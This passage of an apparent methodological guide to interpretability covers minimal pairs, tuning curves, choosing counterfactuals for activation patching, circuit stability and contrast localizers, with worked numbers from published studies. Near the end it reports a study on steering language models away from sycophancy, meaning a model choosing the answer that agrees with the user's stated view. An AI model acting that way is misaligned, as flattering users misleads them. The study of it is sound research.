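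where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups and n is the number of sentences in each. For each phenomenon they kept the 1% of units with the highest t. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers of 1,600 units, that is 768 units.

The selected units were stable. The researchers split the pairs for one phenomenon in half and repeated the selection on each half. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with about 1% for randomly assigned labels. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on unseen pairs by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma.

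Three kinds of agreement stood out. Determiner–noun agreement covers "these books", subject–verb agreement covers "the books are", and anaphor agreement covers "the girl saw herself". The overlaps below are shares of the selected 1%:

| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Between phenomena within determiner–noun agreement | 69% |
| Between phenomena within subject–verb agreement | 40% |
| Between phenomena within anaphor agreement | 23% |
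| One kind of agreement with the others | 15–23% |
| Agreement with other grammatical phenomena | 6–8% |

Two of the determiner–noun sets shared 86% of their units, even though one creates the error by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner. These units are therefore unlikely to be simply responding to the edited word. Different kinds of agreement share fewer than a quarter of their units, which is still well above chance.

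The choice of statistic also affects which units are selected. The Welch test ignores the pairing, so a unit with a small, consistent response can rank below one with a larger but less consistent response. Taking absolute values hides any unit that reverses its sign, since −3 and 3 have the same magnitude.

### Ungrammatical or merely improbable

The two sentences in such a pair differ in more than grammaticality. Most importantly, the model usually assigns the ungrammatical one a lower probability. This is hard to avoid with *BLiMP* pairs, because a model passes the test by giving the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The more pairs the model passes, the closer grammaticality and higher probability come to coinciding in every pair. A unit that responds to surprising text could therefore appear among the "agreement" units without representing agreement.

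Kryvosheieva and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that their agreement units respond to odd sentences in general. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with words of similar length and frequency, checked by hand that the results were still grammatical, and used these sentences to select units again. The new units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, from which the researchers conclude that the agreement units primarily capture syntax. However, this overlap is only slightly below the 15–23% between kinds of agreement, and it is higher than the 6–8% between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some of the overlap between kinds of agreement may therefore come from a response to unexpected words. The comparison is rough, because the word-swap sets mixed sentences from all the phenomena.

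A sharper test would use grammatical sentences to which the model assigns low probability and ungrammatical ones to which it assigns high probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain how to find such sentences in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They treat a sentence's probability as the product of two influences: how likely anyone is to express that message, and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. A grammatical sentence can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one if its message is unlikely enough. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. A unit that represents grammatical errors should respond to "The moon emerge", while a unit that represents surprise should respond more to "The moons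 emerge".

Evidence suggests that models represent grammaticality separately from probability, at least in part. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to tell ordinary sentences from copies with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. Its scores correlated only weakly with sentence probability. It was better than probability at detecting ungrammatical sentences and worse at detecting implausible ones, as a grammar probe should be. Li and Kim likewise found that other sentence properties could not fully explain their directions. But both studies used directions across many units, so they don't show what the individual agreement units respond to.

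The researcher can also avoid the problem by changing the claim. If the question is how a model tracks the subject's number, both versions can be grammatical. Arora and colleagues chose their source material for this reason, although it had far fewer examples than *BLiMP*. For a claim about errors themselves, a set of four sentences helps:

| | "is" | "are" |
|---|---|---|
| "The author" | grammatical | ungrammatical |
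| "The authors" | ungrammatical | grammatical |

Each word now appears equally often in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so a response to "are" or to "authors" alone cancels out. The component could still be responding to how probable a sentence is rather than to whether it is grammatical.

### Graded versions and tuning curves

A minimal pair tests only two values of a property, so it can't show how a component responds across the full range. If a neuron in an image model had an activation of 1 for a line at 0 degrees, 9 at 45 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees, a researcher who compared only 0 with 90 would find no difference and might conclude that the neuron ignores orientation. A graded set changes one property in small steps while keeping the rest fixed, and plotting activation against that property gives a tuning curve.

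The method comes from visual neuroscience. A well-known use of it on an artificial network is *Curve Detectors* (Distill, 2020), which examines ten neurons that seem to respond to curves at particular angles, all in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Photographs alone were not enough to confirm this. Many of the images that most activated one neuron were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector, and photographs don't come labelled with the angle and radius of the curves in them.

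The researchers drew their own curves, varying the orientation and radius in small steps. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Each neuron's activation had a single peak around its preferred orientation. As one neuron's activation fell, another's rose, so together they covered the full circle. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and even partly to straight edges.

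This last result suggested that the neurons might instead respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles and then rounded them step by step into smooth arcs. The strongest activation increased at every step. The series shows that roundness itself raises the activation, whereas a single pair of a curve and an angle would have shown only which shape activates the neurons more.

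Barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or radius could move the activation by several standard deviations, so a researcher who had drawn only one curve and one comparison shape might have picked an unusual case. Drawings are also unlike the photographs the network learned from, so Nick Cammarata, one of the article's authors, sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Images he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activation. Cammarata and his coauthors attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible, since many images he had not labelled as curves turned out to contain subtle ones.

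A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), built artificial curve neurons by hand and compared them with the natural ones on the same kind of drawings. Both responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. For text, the simplest equivalent is changing a number in an otherwise fixed sentence, as in some templates meant to evoke an emotion.

### Why no edit is perfectly minimal

"Author" and "authors" differ in frequency as well as number, as do "key" and "keys". They may also split into tokens differently, and a sentence about several authors may be more or less plausible than one about a single author. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues call minimal pairs a theoretical ideal, because two sentences with different words nearly always convey slightly different messages.

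The more the two sentences in a pair differed in meaning, as measured by a separate model that places similar sentences close together, the weaker the correlation generally was between their probabilities. Less minimal pairs therefore cancel less of the shared variation that the paired statistic relies on removing.

Automatic methods add errors of their own. *BLiMP* fills its templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items and occasionally produces implausible sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian counterpart built from existing texts, reports that about 2,235 of 2,350 checked pairs isolated the intended phenomenon. The other 5% would barely change a large average effect, but they could account for a small one.

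Matching also has limits. In the word-swap control for the agreement units, replacement words could differ from the originals by one unit on the logarithmic Zipf scale of word frequency, so a "matched" word could be ten times as common as the original.

No single pair can be perfect, so the researcher has to choose pairs whose imperfections cancel across the set. "Authors" is probably rarer than "author", but "parents" is more common than "parent". A set with enough nouns of both kinds no longer links plurality to low frequency. Including irregular plurals such as "children" likewise breaks the link between plurality and a final "s". Recording the frequency, token count and sentence probability of every version also lets the researcher check whether the difference in activation remains among pairs where these values are nearly equal.

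### Pairs the model would never write

A well-matched pair can still mislead if both versions are unlike anything the model produces. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed this in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* by testing hypotheses they knew to be implausible. One was that English–German translation systems constantly use the vague noun "Ding" ("thing"), and another was that they put nouns in the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative. Both errors are very rare in machine translations.

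For each hypothesis, they took human translations, made a wrong version of each, and checked which version the system assigned a higher probability. They tested large systems and smaller "distilled" ones, trained to imitate the large ones. The distilled systems assigned the wrong version a higher probability in 5.3% of the "Ding" pairs and 8.8% of the genitive pairs. From these figures alone, a researcher might report two weaknesses that the systems do not show when they translate.

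In one example, a system scored its own translation of a sentence about a committee vote at −0.09, the correct human translation at −3.61, and the version with "Ding" at −2.34. These scores are average log probabilities per token, so values nearer zero mean more probable text. The wrong version scored higher than the correct one, but the system would have produced neither. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from the output of commercial translation systems instead, the correct version scored −0.09 and the wrong one −1.25. Across the whole set, the share of pairs in which the wrong version scored higher fell to 1.3% for "Ding" and 0.4% for the genitive.

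After the switch to machine-written pairs, errors that translation systems do make still showed up. For omitted clauses, the distilled systems ranked the wrong version higher in 13.7% of pairs, down from 28.7% before the switch.

Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-generated text for testing what a model will do in ordinary use, and human-written text for testing how it handles unlikely input. Machine-generated text often avoids the difficult construction altogether. The released genitive set shrank from 3,404 pairs to 635.

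Their experiments measured output probabilities, so applying the argument to activations is a reasonable extrapolation. A neuron's response to a sentence that the model considers very improbable may be poor evidence of its role in ordinary text. A researcher can generate the original sentences with the model and then edit them. The edited sentences will tend to be less probable, which is another reason to start half of the pairs from each side of the contrast.

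This advice seems to conflict with Gardner and colleagues, who want experts to write contrast sets without using a model, so that the sets don't reflect one model's quirks. They mainly worry about people watching a model's answers while choosing the edits. A researcher can follow both pieces of advice by letting the model supply the sentences and fixing the rules for editing them before looking at any activations.

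### Ready-made pairs

Using an existing collection saves work, and its pairs were not written to support the researcher's hypothesis. *BLiMP*, from December 2019, suits questions about grammatical errors. Popa and colleagues report that a majority of human judges agreed with its labels for 96.4% of the pairs checked. They list successors in Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and Italian, as well as MultiBLiMP, which covers agreement in 101 languages. Their Romanian set, from November 2026, has 493 pairs written by linguists and 5,942 generated with a language model and checked by people.

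*BLiMPPI* (2026) extends the format to polarity items, words such as "ever" that normally need a negative or similar context. Across the 28 languages it shares with MultiBLiMP, six models averaged 89.7% on its pairs and 94.4% on MultiBLiMP's. The gap was much wider in some languages, at almost 20 points in Icelandic, so researchers have to check that a model handles both versions for each language and phenomenon.

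*CausalGym*, from February 2024, suits questions about how a model uses a property, because both versions in a pair are grammatical and each calls for a different next word. It has 29 tasks, with templates that can generate many pairs. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that transplanting the activation along it changes the model's prediction, performed best in the original comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) re-examined that result in *Whose Effect Is It?* and found that the learned direction typically scored two to three times as high as transplanting the whole activation, even though the whole activation includes that direction. They attribute most of these excesses to the training objective, which rewards ever larger effects. A researcher who uses these pairs should therefore report the whole-activation result beside any learned direction.

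## Choosing counterfactual inputs for activation patching

Comparing activations on a minimal pair shows where a model distinguishes the two inputs, but not whether that difference affects its output. Activation patching tests whether it does, and the result depends on which second input the researcher picks.

### A patching run in numbers

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which should be completed with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which should be completed with "Paris". Researchers usually call the original input the clean prompt and the counterfactual the corrupted prompt, even when both are ordinary sentences. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then repeats the corrupted run once for each component, replacing that component's activation with the one from the clean run.

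The output is usually measured in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each token before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference here is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". With invented scores:

| Run | "Rome" | "Paris" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Patched | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The normalized effect is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

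normalized effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75.

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. A negative value means the patched activation moved the output further from "Rome". The effects of different components don't have to add up to 1, since a later component may pass on what an earlier one computed. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little, so the researcher should leave such pairs out.

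*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference because it isn't affected by components that raise both answers' logits equally. If a head adds 2 to the logit of every city, "Rome" and "Paris" both gain 2 and the difference stays the same.

### Restoring and corrupting

The example above uses denoising, or restoring, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising, or corrupting, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the clean one. Under the same formula, corrupting an activation that doesn't matter gives 1, and corrupting one that the behaviour fully depends on gives 0.

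Heimersheim and Nanda show with a hypothetical circuit that the two directions can give opposite results. Component C drives the output and receives signals from A and B:

| How C works | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs only one of them | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

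The same goes for B. A researcher who only restores single components would miss A and B when C needs both, and one who only corrupts single components would miss them when either is enough.

Their other example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. Restoring the neuron recovers the prediction, but restoring the head does not, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace".

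The head would pass the same test if the researcher replaced only "Nobel" in the corrupted prompt and kept "Peace". The neuron would still get the input it needs from "Peace", and restoring the head would supply the rest. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when a researcher is still looking for the relevant components. Small changes make restoring more sensitive and make corrupting less likely to flag a large part of the model.

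A successful restoration also gives little evidence about earlier components. The neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution, so restoring the neuron succeeds whether or not we also restore the head.

### Causes that patching misses

Methods that change something and watch for an effect can miss a cause when several causes are each enough on their own, as when either A or B alone can produce C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes this as one of two general problems with such methods.

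This happens in real models, where some attention heads are backups that do little until another head fails, then replace part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost effect. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and backups replace 70% of that, corrupting the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.6. A drop of that size is usually still visible, but a smaller head's effect could be indistinguishable from noise, and a head with a perfect backup would seem to do nothing.

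Restoring clean activations reveals the main head but probably not its backup, because the backup does little on the clean prompt and its activation there contains little to restore. To find the backup, a researcher can corrupt the main head first and then corrupt the other heads one at a time. This requires already suspecting the main head. Otherwise the researcher has to search pairs of heads, and GPT-2 small, a common test model, has 10,296 pairs among its 144 attention heads.

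The other problem is that effects do not always pass along a chain. Suppose component A feeds into component B, which can have an activation of 0, 1 or 2, and the output changes only when B is 0. Patching A with one counterfactual moves B from 1 to 2, which has no effect on the output. Patching B directly with another counterfactual moves it from 1 to 0 and changes the output. A researcher who draws a circuit diagram from separately tested connections should also test the whole path, using the same counterfactual throughout.

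### The counterfactual sets the question

Patching a component can only change the output if its activation differs between the two prompts. The choice of counterfactual therefore determines which components a researcher can find. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with variations on the Colosseum prompt:

| Clean prompt | Counterfactual | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | "Il Colosseo è dentro" | The language | Where the model represents the language of the prompt |
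| "The Colosseum is in" | "The Louvre is in" | The landmark | Where it handles the landmark and recalls its location |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | The requested attribute | Where it determines which fact to recall |

Patching with the Italian prompt might not reveal the components that recall the location, because the model may use the same components in both languages. Patching with the Louvre prompt would not reveal a component that represents only that the answer is a place. Neither result would show that these components are irrelevant to answering the question.

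The choice is harder when a task involves several properties at once. In indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in the field, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, provide eight counterfactuals for each sentence of this kind. Five of them, applied to Mary and John, are:

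| Change | Names in order | Answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mary, John, John | Mary | |
| A third person gives the apple | Mary, John, Bob | None | Whether any name is repeated |
| New names throughout | Alice, Bob, Bob | Alice | The answer, but not its position |
| The first two names trade places | John, Mary, John | Mary | The answer's position, but not the answer |
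| The other name is repeated | Mary, John, Mary | John | The answer and its position |
| Both of the last two changes | John, Mary, Mary | John | The answer, but not its position |

A researcher who used only "Mary, John, Mary" could not tell a head that carries a name from a head that carries a position, because that input changes both the name and the position. Mueller and colleagues used the last three counterfactuals to separate the two in four GPT-2 small heads that make the model less likely to answer with the repeated name. When they assigned each whole head to one kind of information or the other, the best match had three heads carrying the repeated name's position and one carrying its identity.

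Swapping in a random name can change the task to choosing the indirect object over a random name, as Mueller and colleagues point out. If the counterfactual replaces "Mary" with "Alice", the logit difference compares the two names, but only "Mary" appears in the original sentence. A component that favours any name in the text would then look useful, even if it has no information about who receives the apple. If the counterfactual uses "Mary, John, Mary" instead, the logit difference compares "Mary" with "John". Both appear in the original sentence, so favouring names from the text is not enough.

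Which word the researcher changes also matters. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" in such sentences with "Mary" and patched every attention head in GPT-2 small. Using the logit difference, they detected one of the three known "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method detected all three.

Some counterfactuals also rule out certain ways of measuring the output. When "Mary" replaced the second "John", the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One head that works against the correct answer scored −0.022, too close to the average head's score to count as a detection. The head was detectable by logit difference, which has no such floor. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability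 fell to 0.0005, and they could no longer use it to detect either of the two heads known to work against the correct answer.

### Noise or a related word

To study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of the words that name the subject, instead of using a second prompt. This is convenient because it works on any sentence and doesn't require finding a matching word.

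Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a related one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, consistent with the view that MLPs in the early and middle layers recall facts. With word replacement, the peak was barely noticeable. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

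The noise appeared to disrupt more than the information it was meant to remove. On clean sentences about people like Mary and John, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing the second mention of the repeated name with the other person's name reversed the two people's roles but left the heads' behavior otherwise the same. Adding noise split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers had a normalized effect of 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise.

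Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not dismiss the earlier results as illusions. In some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. They still recommend word replacement wherever a suitable word exists, because the model then processes the kind of text it was trained on. Noise also provides no alternative answer for the logit difference, and its strength is hard to set. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still answer correctly.

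Replacement prompts are now standard in the *MIB* benchmark, which fixes the counterfactuals for every example in advance so everyone tests methods on the same pairs. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on a competition in which four teams submitted ten methods under these conditions.

*MIB* also compares patching in counterfactual activations with patching in a component's average activation over a data set. The average depends on which texts the researcher includes, so choosing them is much like choosing an unpaired comparison group. The paper scores circuits by how far their behaviour is from the full model's, with 0 as the best score. Circuits for indirect object identification found with one fast approximation to patching scored 0.03 in GPT-2 small with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with averages. In Gemma-2 2B the scores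 were 0.06 and 0.25.

This comparison favours counterfactuals because the benchmark also used counterfactual activations to test the finished circuits. The researchers also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so that they could check the connections directly. In that model, the same method did slightly better with averages (AUROC 0.78) than with counterfactuals (0.73). The main advantage of a counterfactual prompt is therefore that the researcher knows what the patch changes, though using one does not guarantee a more accurate circuit.

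As in any minimal pair, the related word may differ from the original in token count and frequency, and token frequency can affect which circuit a researcher finds.

### Pairs that separate rival hypotheses

Predicting exactly what the output should be after a patch is a stronger test than checking whether the output changes. In this kind of test, the base is the input that receives the transplanted activation, and the source is the input that supplies it.

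Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The model might compute X + Y first and then add Z, or it might keep the numbers separate until late in the computation. For example, the base input is (4, 2, 8), which sums to 14, and the source input is (3, 9, 7). If a component carries X + Y, patching its activation from the source run into the base run replaces 4 + 2 with 3 + 9, and the model should answer 12 + 8 = 20. (The paper's example gives 19 because it adds 3 and 9 as 11.) If the component carries only X, the patch replaces 4 with 3, and the model should answer 3 + 2 + 8 = 13.

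Patching from the source (3, 2, 7) gives 5 + 8 = 13 if the component carries X + Y, and 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 if it carries X. The results match because Y is 2 in both the base and the source. Testing more pairs in which the base and source have the same Y would not help distinguish the two hypotheses.

Even the better source separates only some of the possibilities. The table gives the predicted answer for everything the component might carry:

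| What the component carries | Source (3, 9, 7) | Source (3, 2, 7) | Source (5, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Y | 21 | 14 | 16 |
| Z | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| X + Y | 20 | 13 | 17 |
| X + Z | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Y + Z | 20 | 13 | 12 |
| X + Y + Z | 19 | 12 | 13 |

With the source (3, 9, 7), an answer of 20 rules out X alone but fits both X + Y and Y + Z. The source (5, 4, 4) gives a different answer for every row, and none of them is 14, the answer if the patch does nothing. The answers all differ because this source changes X, Y and Z by 1, 2 and −4, and no two combinations of these changes have the same sum. A researcher can fill in a table like this before running the model and discard any source for which the main competing hypotheses predict the same answer.

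Pîslar and colleagues tested these hypotheses on many pairs, using directions they had trained to match each hypothesis. Up to layer 4, the results fitted a model that holds the three numbers separately. In the next layers, X + Y matched the model's answers better than the other two partial sums did, but imperfectly. By layer 11, only the complete sum fitted. They concluded that in the intermediate layers the model represents different quantities for different inputs, so even a well-chosen single pair would not have been enough.

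The same check works for text. *MIB* includes multiple-choice questions, such as one where salmon is pink and the options are A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (pink), so the correct answer is D. A late component might carry the correct option's position, or already carry its letter. Suppose the source moves "pink" to third place and keeps the letters. The patched model should then answer C in either case, because C is both the base's third letter and the source's answer. If the source also changes the letters to E, Z, F and L, the patched model should still answer C if the component carries the position, but F if it carries the letter.

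The more informative source input is also harder for some models. With both changes, accuracy fell from 100% to 74% for Gemma-2 2B and from 100% to 60% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues excluded every example in which the model got the base or a counterfactual wrong, so the results apply only to questions it could answer in both forms.

Random pairs can also include many uninformative cases. To find a component that carries the one in two-digit addition, a researcher might use 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The source has no carry, so the patched model should answer 32 instead of 42. But in about half of all random pairs, the base and source agree on whether there is a carry. The patch should then change nothing, so a component with no role in carrying would pass the test. *MIB* therefore uses random pairs for only half of its set and fills the other half with pairs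 for which the answer should change.

### How much the circuit depends on the choice

When several counterfactuals seem equally reasonable, a researcher needs to know whether they lead to the same components. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein much as text models predict words. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, which the model could predict from the other copy. Their counterfactuals corrupted that other copy.

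They searched for circuits in the model ESM-3 using four kinds of damage. In this example the intact copy is KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG, with one letter for each amino acid:

| Damage | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace every amino acid with a similar one | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA |
| Replace half of them with very different ones | KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI |
| Shuffle the order | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG |
| Hide them all | All 16 positions masked |

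Two amino acids are "similar" if evolution often substitutes one for the other. Each circuit had to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance, which the researchers calculated with the same kind of ratio as the patching formula. Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits overall, although for exact repeats the half-replaced version needed about as many components. The smallest circuits lay largely inside the larger ones, and circuits found with one kind of damage also worked well when tested with another.

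The smaller circuits probably result from a smaller change to the input. A similar amino acid keeps many of the original's chemical properties, so components that respond to those properties have nearly the same activation on both inputs, and patching them has little effect. Shuffling or hiding the segment changes more properties, so the circuit includes more components.

The individual neurons identified depended somewhat more on the choice of counterfactual. When Pomerants and colleagues switched from similar amino acids to shuffling, they recovered 83.29% of the neurons they had found before, and 73.5% of those that matched a biological concept, such as a group of similar amino acids. A claim about a particular neuron might therefore not hold under a different counterfactual, although the main finding did.

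Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found much less stability. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and completing a span of years with a later year. For each, they made 100 new data sets by randomly drawing examples from the original, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each data set. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. This ratio averaged 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would have about 72 in common.

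Part of the reason is that a connection's importance varies between inputs. When Méloux and colleagues measured it exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. When they used a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A connection near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit depending on which examples are in the set.

In another experiment, counterfactuals were created by adding noise to the embeddings in GPT-2 small, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them varied most at around 0.2. Because this experiment used noise, it doesn't show how much the circuits would change if one well-matched replacement word were swapped for another.

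In their results for the instruction-tuned Llama model, replacing activations with averages on the task with years gave a circuit of 28 connections, and using counterfactual activations gave one of 16. The overlap was 0.571, which is 16 divided by 28, so the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. For subject–verb agreement, the circuits had 24 and 25 connections and an overlap of 0.96, so again one contained the other. As in the protein study, the choice of replacement changed how much the circuit included beyond a shared core.

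The two studies may disagree largely because they compared parts of different sizes. Pomerants and colleagues mostly compared whole attention heads and MLPs, while Méloux and colleagues compared single connections. In the protein study, larger parts also recurred more consistently across searches of a single model, ESM-3. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any of five searches, 149 appeared in at least four. Of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in any search, 3,394 appeared in at least four.

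Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the counterfactual and repeating the search on at least 100 resampled data sets. They tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one team used resampling to improve the circuit itself, by removing connections that helped the model on some samples and hurt it on others. Researchers making claims about particular components can also use resampling, and report the components that appear under several counterfactuals and in most resamples separately from those that depend on a single choice.

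## Building groups of inputs and choosing the comparison group

Researchers use groups of inputs instead of pairs to study properties that a single edit can't change. One edit can make a noun plural or replace one landmark with another, but making a story sad requires changing its events, details and wording together. Changing "happy" to "sad" in a story about a birthday party leaves the cake and the laughter in place. Styles such as sarcasm and situations such as a character holding a false belief raise the same difficulty.

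### From varied texts to one direction

The researcher first lists varied topics and collects texts on each one, both with and without the property. They then average the activations over the tokens of each text, and over the texts in each group. Finally, they subtract a reference, usually the average of the comparison group.

Crossing makes every topic equally common in both groups, which keeps topic from becoming a confound. Averaging reduces the effect of incidental differences between single texts, but making the standard error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many texts. The comparison group determines what the subtraction removes.

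### Sentences, scrambled words and nonsense

Neuroscientists have a well-tested set of comparison groups for language. They use it in functional localizers, which are experiments that identify a brain region by what it responds to instead of by its anatomy. The set has four kinds of text:

| Text | Example | Real words | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "The farmer carried the basket" | Yes | Yes |
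| Scrambled words | "Basket the carried farmer the" | Yes | No |
| Well-formed nonsense | "The tarpin meggled the prosket" | Mostly no | Yes |
| Scrambled nonwords | "Prosket the meggled tarpin the" | Mostly no | No |

Subtracting the response to scrambled words from the response to sentences removes the effect of individual word meanings and leaves the effect of grammar. Subtracting the response to well-formed nonsense, often called Jabberwocky after Lewis Carroll's poem, removes the effect of grammar and leaves that of word meanings. Subtracting the response to scrambled nonwords leaves the effects of both grammar and word meanings. All three differences also include the effect of the sentence's overall meaning, which requires both real words and grammar.

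In an invented example, a component's response is 10 for sentences, 5 for scrambled words, 4 for well-formed nonsense and 2 for scrambled nonwords. Grammar adds 4 − 2 = 2 to the response when the words are nonsense and 10 − 5 = 5 when they are real. The difference of 3 is an interaction between grammar and real words, like the one between object recognition and name retrieval in the brain-imaging debate of the 1990s. A researcher who used only one of these comparisons would report either 2 or 5 as the effect of grammar.

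*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the localizer to language models. It compared 240 sentences of 12 words with 240 strings of 12 nonwords, and selected the 1% of units with the highest t-values. Kryvosheieva and colleagues later used the same procedure for agreement. Equal word counts don't guarantee equal token counts, since tokenizers usually split invented words into more pieces.

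The selected units responded to new texts much as the brain's language areas do, most strongly to sentences and most weakly to scrambled nonwords. They responded less to arithmetic, computer code and random characters than to language, so they weren't responding to just any structured text. In ten models, disabling the 0.125% of units with the largest differences lowered scores on three language benchmarks with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

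These results show that the units matter for language, but are weaker evidence on whether they matter only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without these units can't understand any task given in words, so a drop in its arithmetic or reasoning performance would be little evidence that the units also support those abilities.

They also tried two narrower localizers. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, they compared stories in which a character holds a false belief with stories in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Both kinds of story contain a wrong representation of the world, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. To find units for demanding reasoning, they compared hard arithmetic problems with easier ones. Disabling the theory of mind units had the expected effect in only four of ten models,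 and disabling the reasoning units did so in three of ten.

The models may really differ, but the theory-of-mind set had only ten stories of each kind, and a unit can easily show a large difference by chance across so few texts. Taking the top 1% also selects the same number of units even if none of them responds to the property. Researchers therefore need to compare the selected units with others. A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), uses random units and the units least active during the task as baselines.

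### Changing only the comparison prompts

A researcher can measure how much a result depends on the comparison group by keeping the target texts fixed and replacing the others. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, did this in Gemma-2-2B for a steering method based on sparse autoencoder features. The method looks for connections between features in successive layers, where a connection requires both features to be active on a prompt and to point in sufficiently similar directions. Each connection gets a score:

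score = share of target prompts with the connection − share of comparison prompts with it.

The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring connections as the circuit. It then makes a steering vector for each layer by averaging the directions of the circuit's features in that layer.

They tested two behaviours. One was continuing web text in a toxic way, and the other was sycophancy, which here means picking the multiple-choice answer that agrees with the user's stated view. The table compares the new result with the original one using overlap, the ratio Méloux and colleagues used to compare circuits, and cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The last column shows how much steering reduced the behaviour's average score.

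| Behaviour | Comparison prompts | Circuit overlap | Cosine similarity of vectors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| | New draw from the same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| | Wikipedia | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| | General web pages | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| | New draw from the same source | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
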